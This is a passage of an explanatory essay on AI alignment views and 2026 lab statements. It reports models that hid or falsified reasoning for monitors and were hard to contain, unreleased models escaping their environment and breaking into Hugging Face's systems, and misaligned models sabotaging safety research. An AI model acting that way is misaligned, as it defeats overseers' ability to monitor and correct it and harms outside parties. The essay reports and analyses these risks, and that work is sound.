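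Developers can learn without waiting for a disaster by studying near misses and by deliberately building misaligned models, called model organisms, to test whether their methods detect and correct the fault. Hubinger considers model organisms one of the best ways to prepare for the hard problems. But they help only to the extent that the artificial fault resembles the real one. Transformer compares this limitation to one in medicine, where about 90% of drugs tested on animals fail in human trials.

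Misalignment also becomes harder to correct if models do the safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that research, perhaps by altering a few experiments, and its successor might inherit the problem. Hubinger therefore wants safeguards that make sabotage difficult even for a misaligned model.

### What the positions imply for two actions

None of these researchers discusses the storage agent, but their arguments can be extended to it. The table compares the storage agent with an agent that could publish a dangerous model's weights.

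| Position | Main worry | Deleting storage volumes | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Loss of human control, now and later | Acceptable if people set the limits and can override the agent | A person should decide |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Mostly agents that set their own objectives | Acceptable with responsible oversight, in whatever form suits the task | A person should decide |
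| Hubinger and Leike | Future agents that people can't check | Little objection on these grounds | Unsafe to leave to an agent whose reasoning nobody can check |
| Barak | Reliability that lags behind the stakes | Acceptable if snapshots keep the stakes low | Current agents are not reliable enough |
| Russell | Extinction | Outside his argument | Needs far stronger evidence, and a regulator to demand it |
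| Garriga-Alonso | Thinks agents with hostile aims are unlikely | Doesn't show that the agent knows whose disk it is | Repeated correction doesn't apply |

Optimists and pessimists agree most about the storage agent. Whether alignment is "solved" hardly affects this case, because the agent's likely mistake comes from missing information and can be repaired from a snapshot. They disagree most about capable agents with wide access, where a hidden aim could matter and nobody could repair the damage.

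Under the earlier decision rule, the agent should nearly always ask before publishing the weights, but requiring approval isn't enough. Suppose publication would cause $1 trillion in harm, the agent is wrong once in a million such decisions, and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes. The loss still averages $500,000 per decision, as much as losing the finance team's disk every time. A company would do better to deny the agent access to the weights.

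### Statements since the essays

Hubinger's warnings became more urgent in 2026, but his argument hardly changed. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He still called the risk from existing models "low" (Nairobi Law Monthly). The 10% is a personal estimate and covers a different outcome from the percentages in his essay, so comparing them can't show whether he has become more pessimistic.

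Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports this and notes that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of opposing mandatory outside audits. Pachocki sees generalization as the fundamental difficulty, meaning whether a model applies the values it learned in training to new situations. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when necessary but can't solve the problem alone.

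Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods to train models on human preferences, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. In a November interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he saw a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if development doesn't slow down. He expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

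### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. These sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for monitors. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

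OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the hardest safety work is still ahead. It said that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

Anonymous testimony can reveal a dispute that companies would prefer to keep private. It can't show how common a view is, because two dozen people who agreed to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample of two large companies, and some work elsewhere. Readers can't judge what each source saw, and Mills gives no test results that outsiders could check. The sources' motives are also unclear. Employees who own shares may lose money by raising safety concerns, but calling a model too powerful to release can make it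 sound more impressive.

Public evidence supports part of the account. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so they are very capable. Hubinger, Pachocki and Christiano have all expressed related fears under their own names. But their statements mostly concern future systems or the pace of development, so they don't confirm that a particular internal model is uncontrollable.

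The report matters little for a storage agent that runs on a model already on sale, at least until the company replaces that model with a stronger one. It matters more for agents inside AI companies, because those agents can take irreversible actions before their models are released. In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development.
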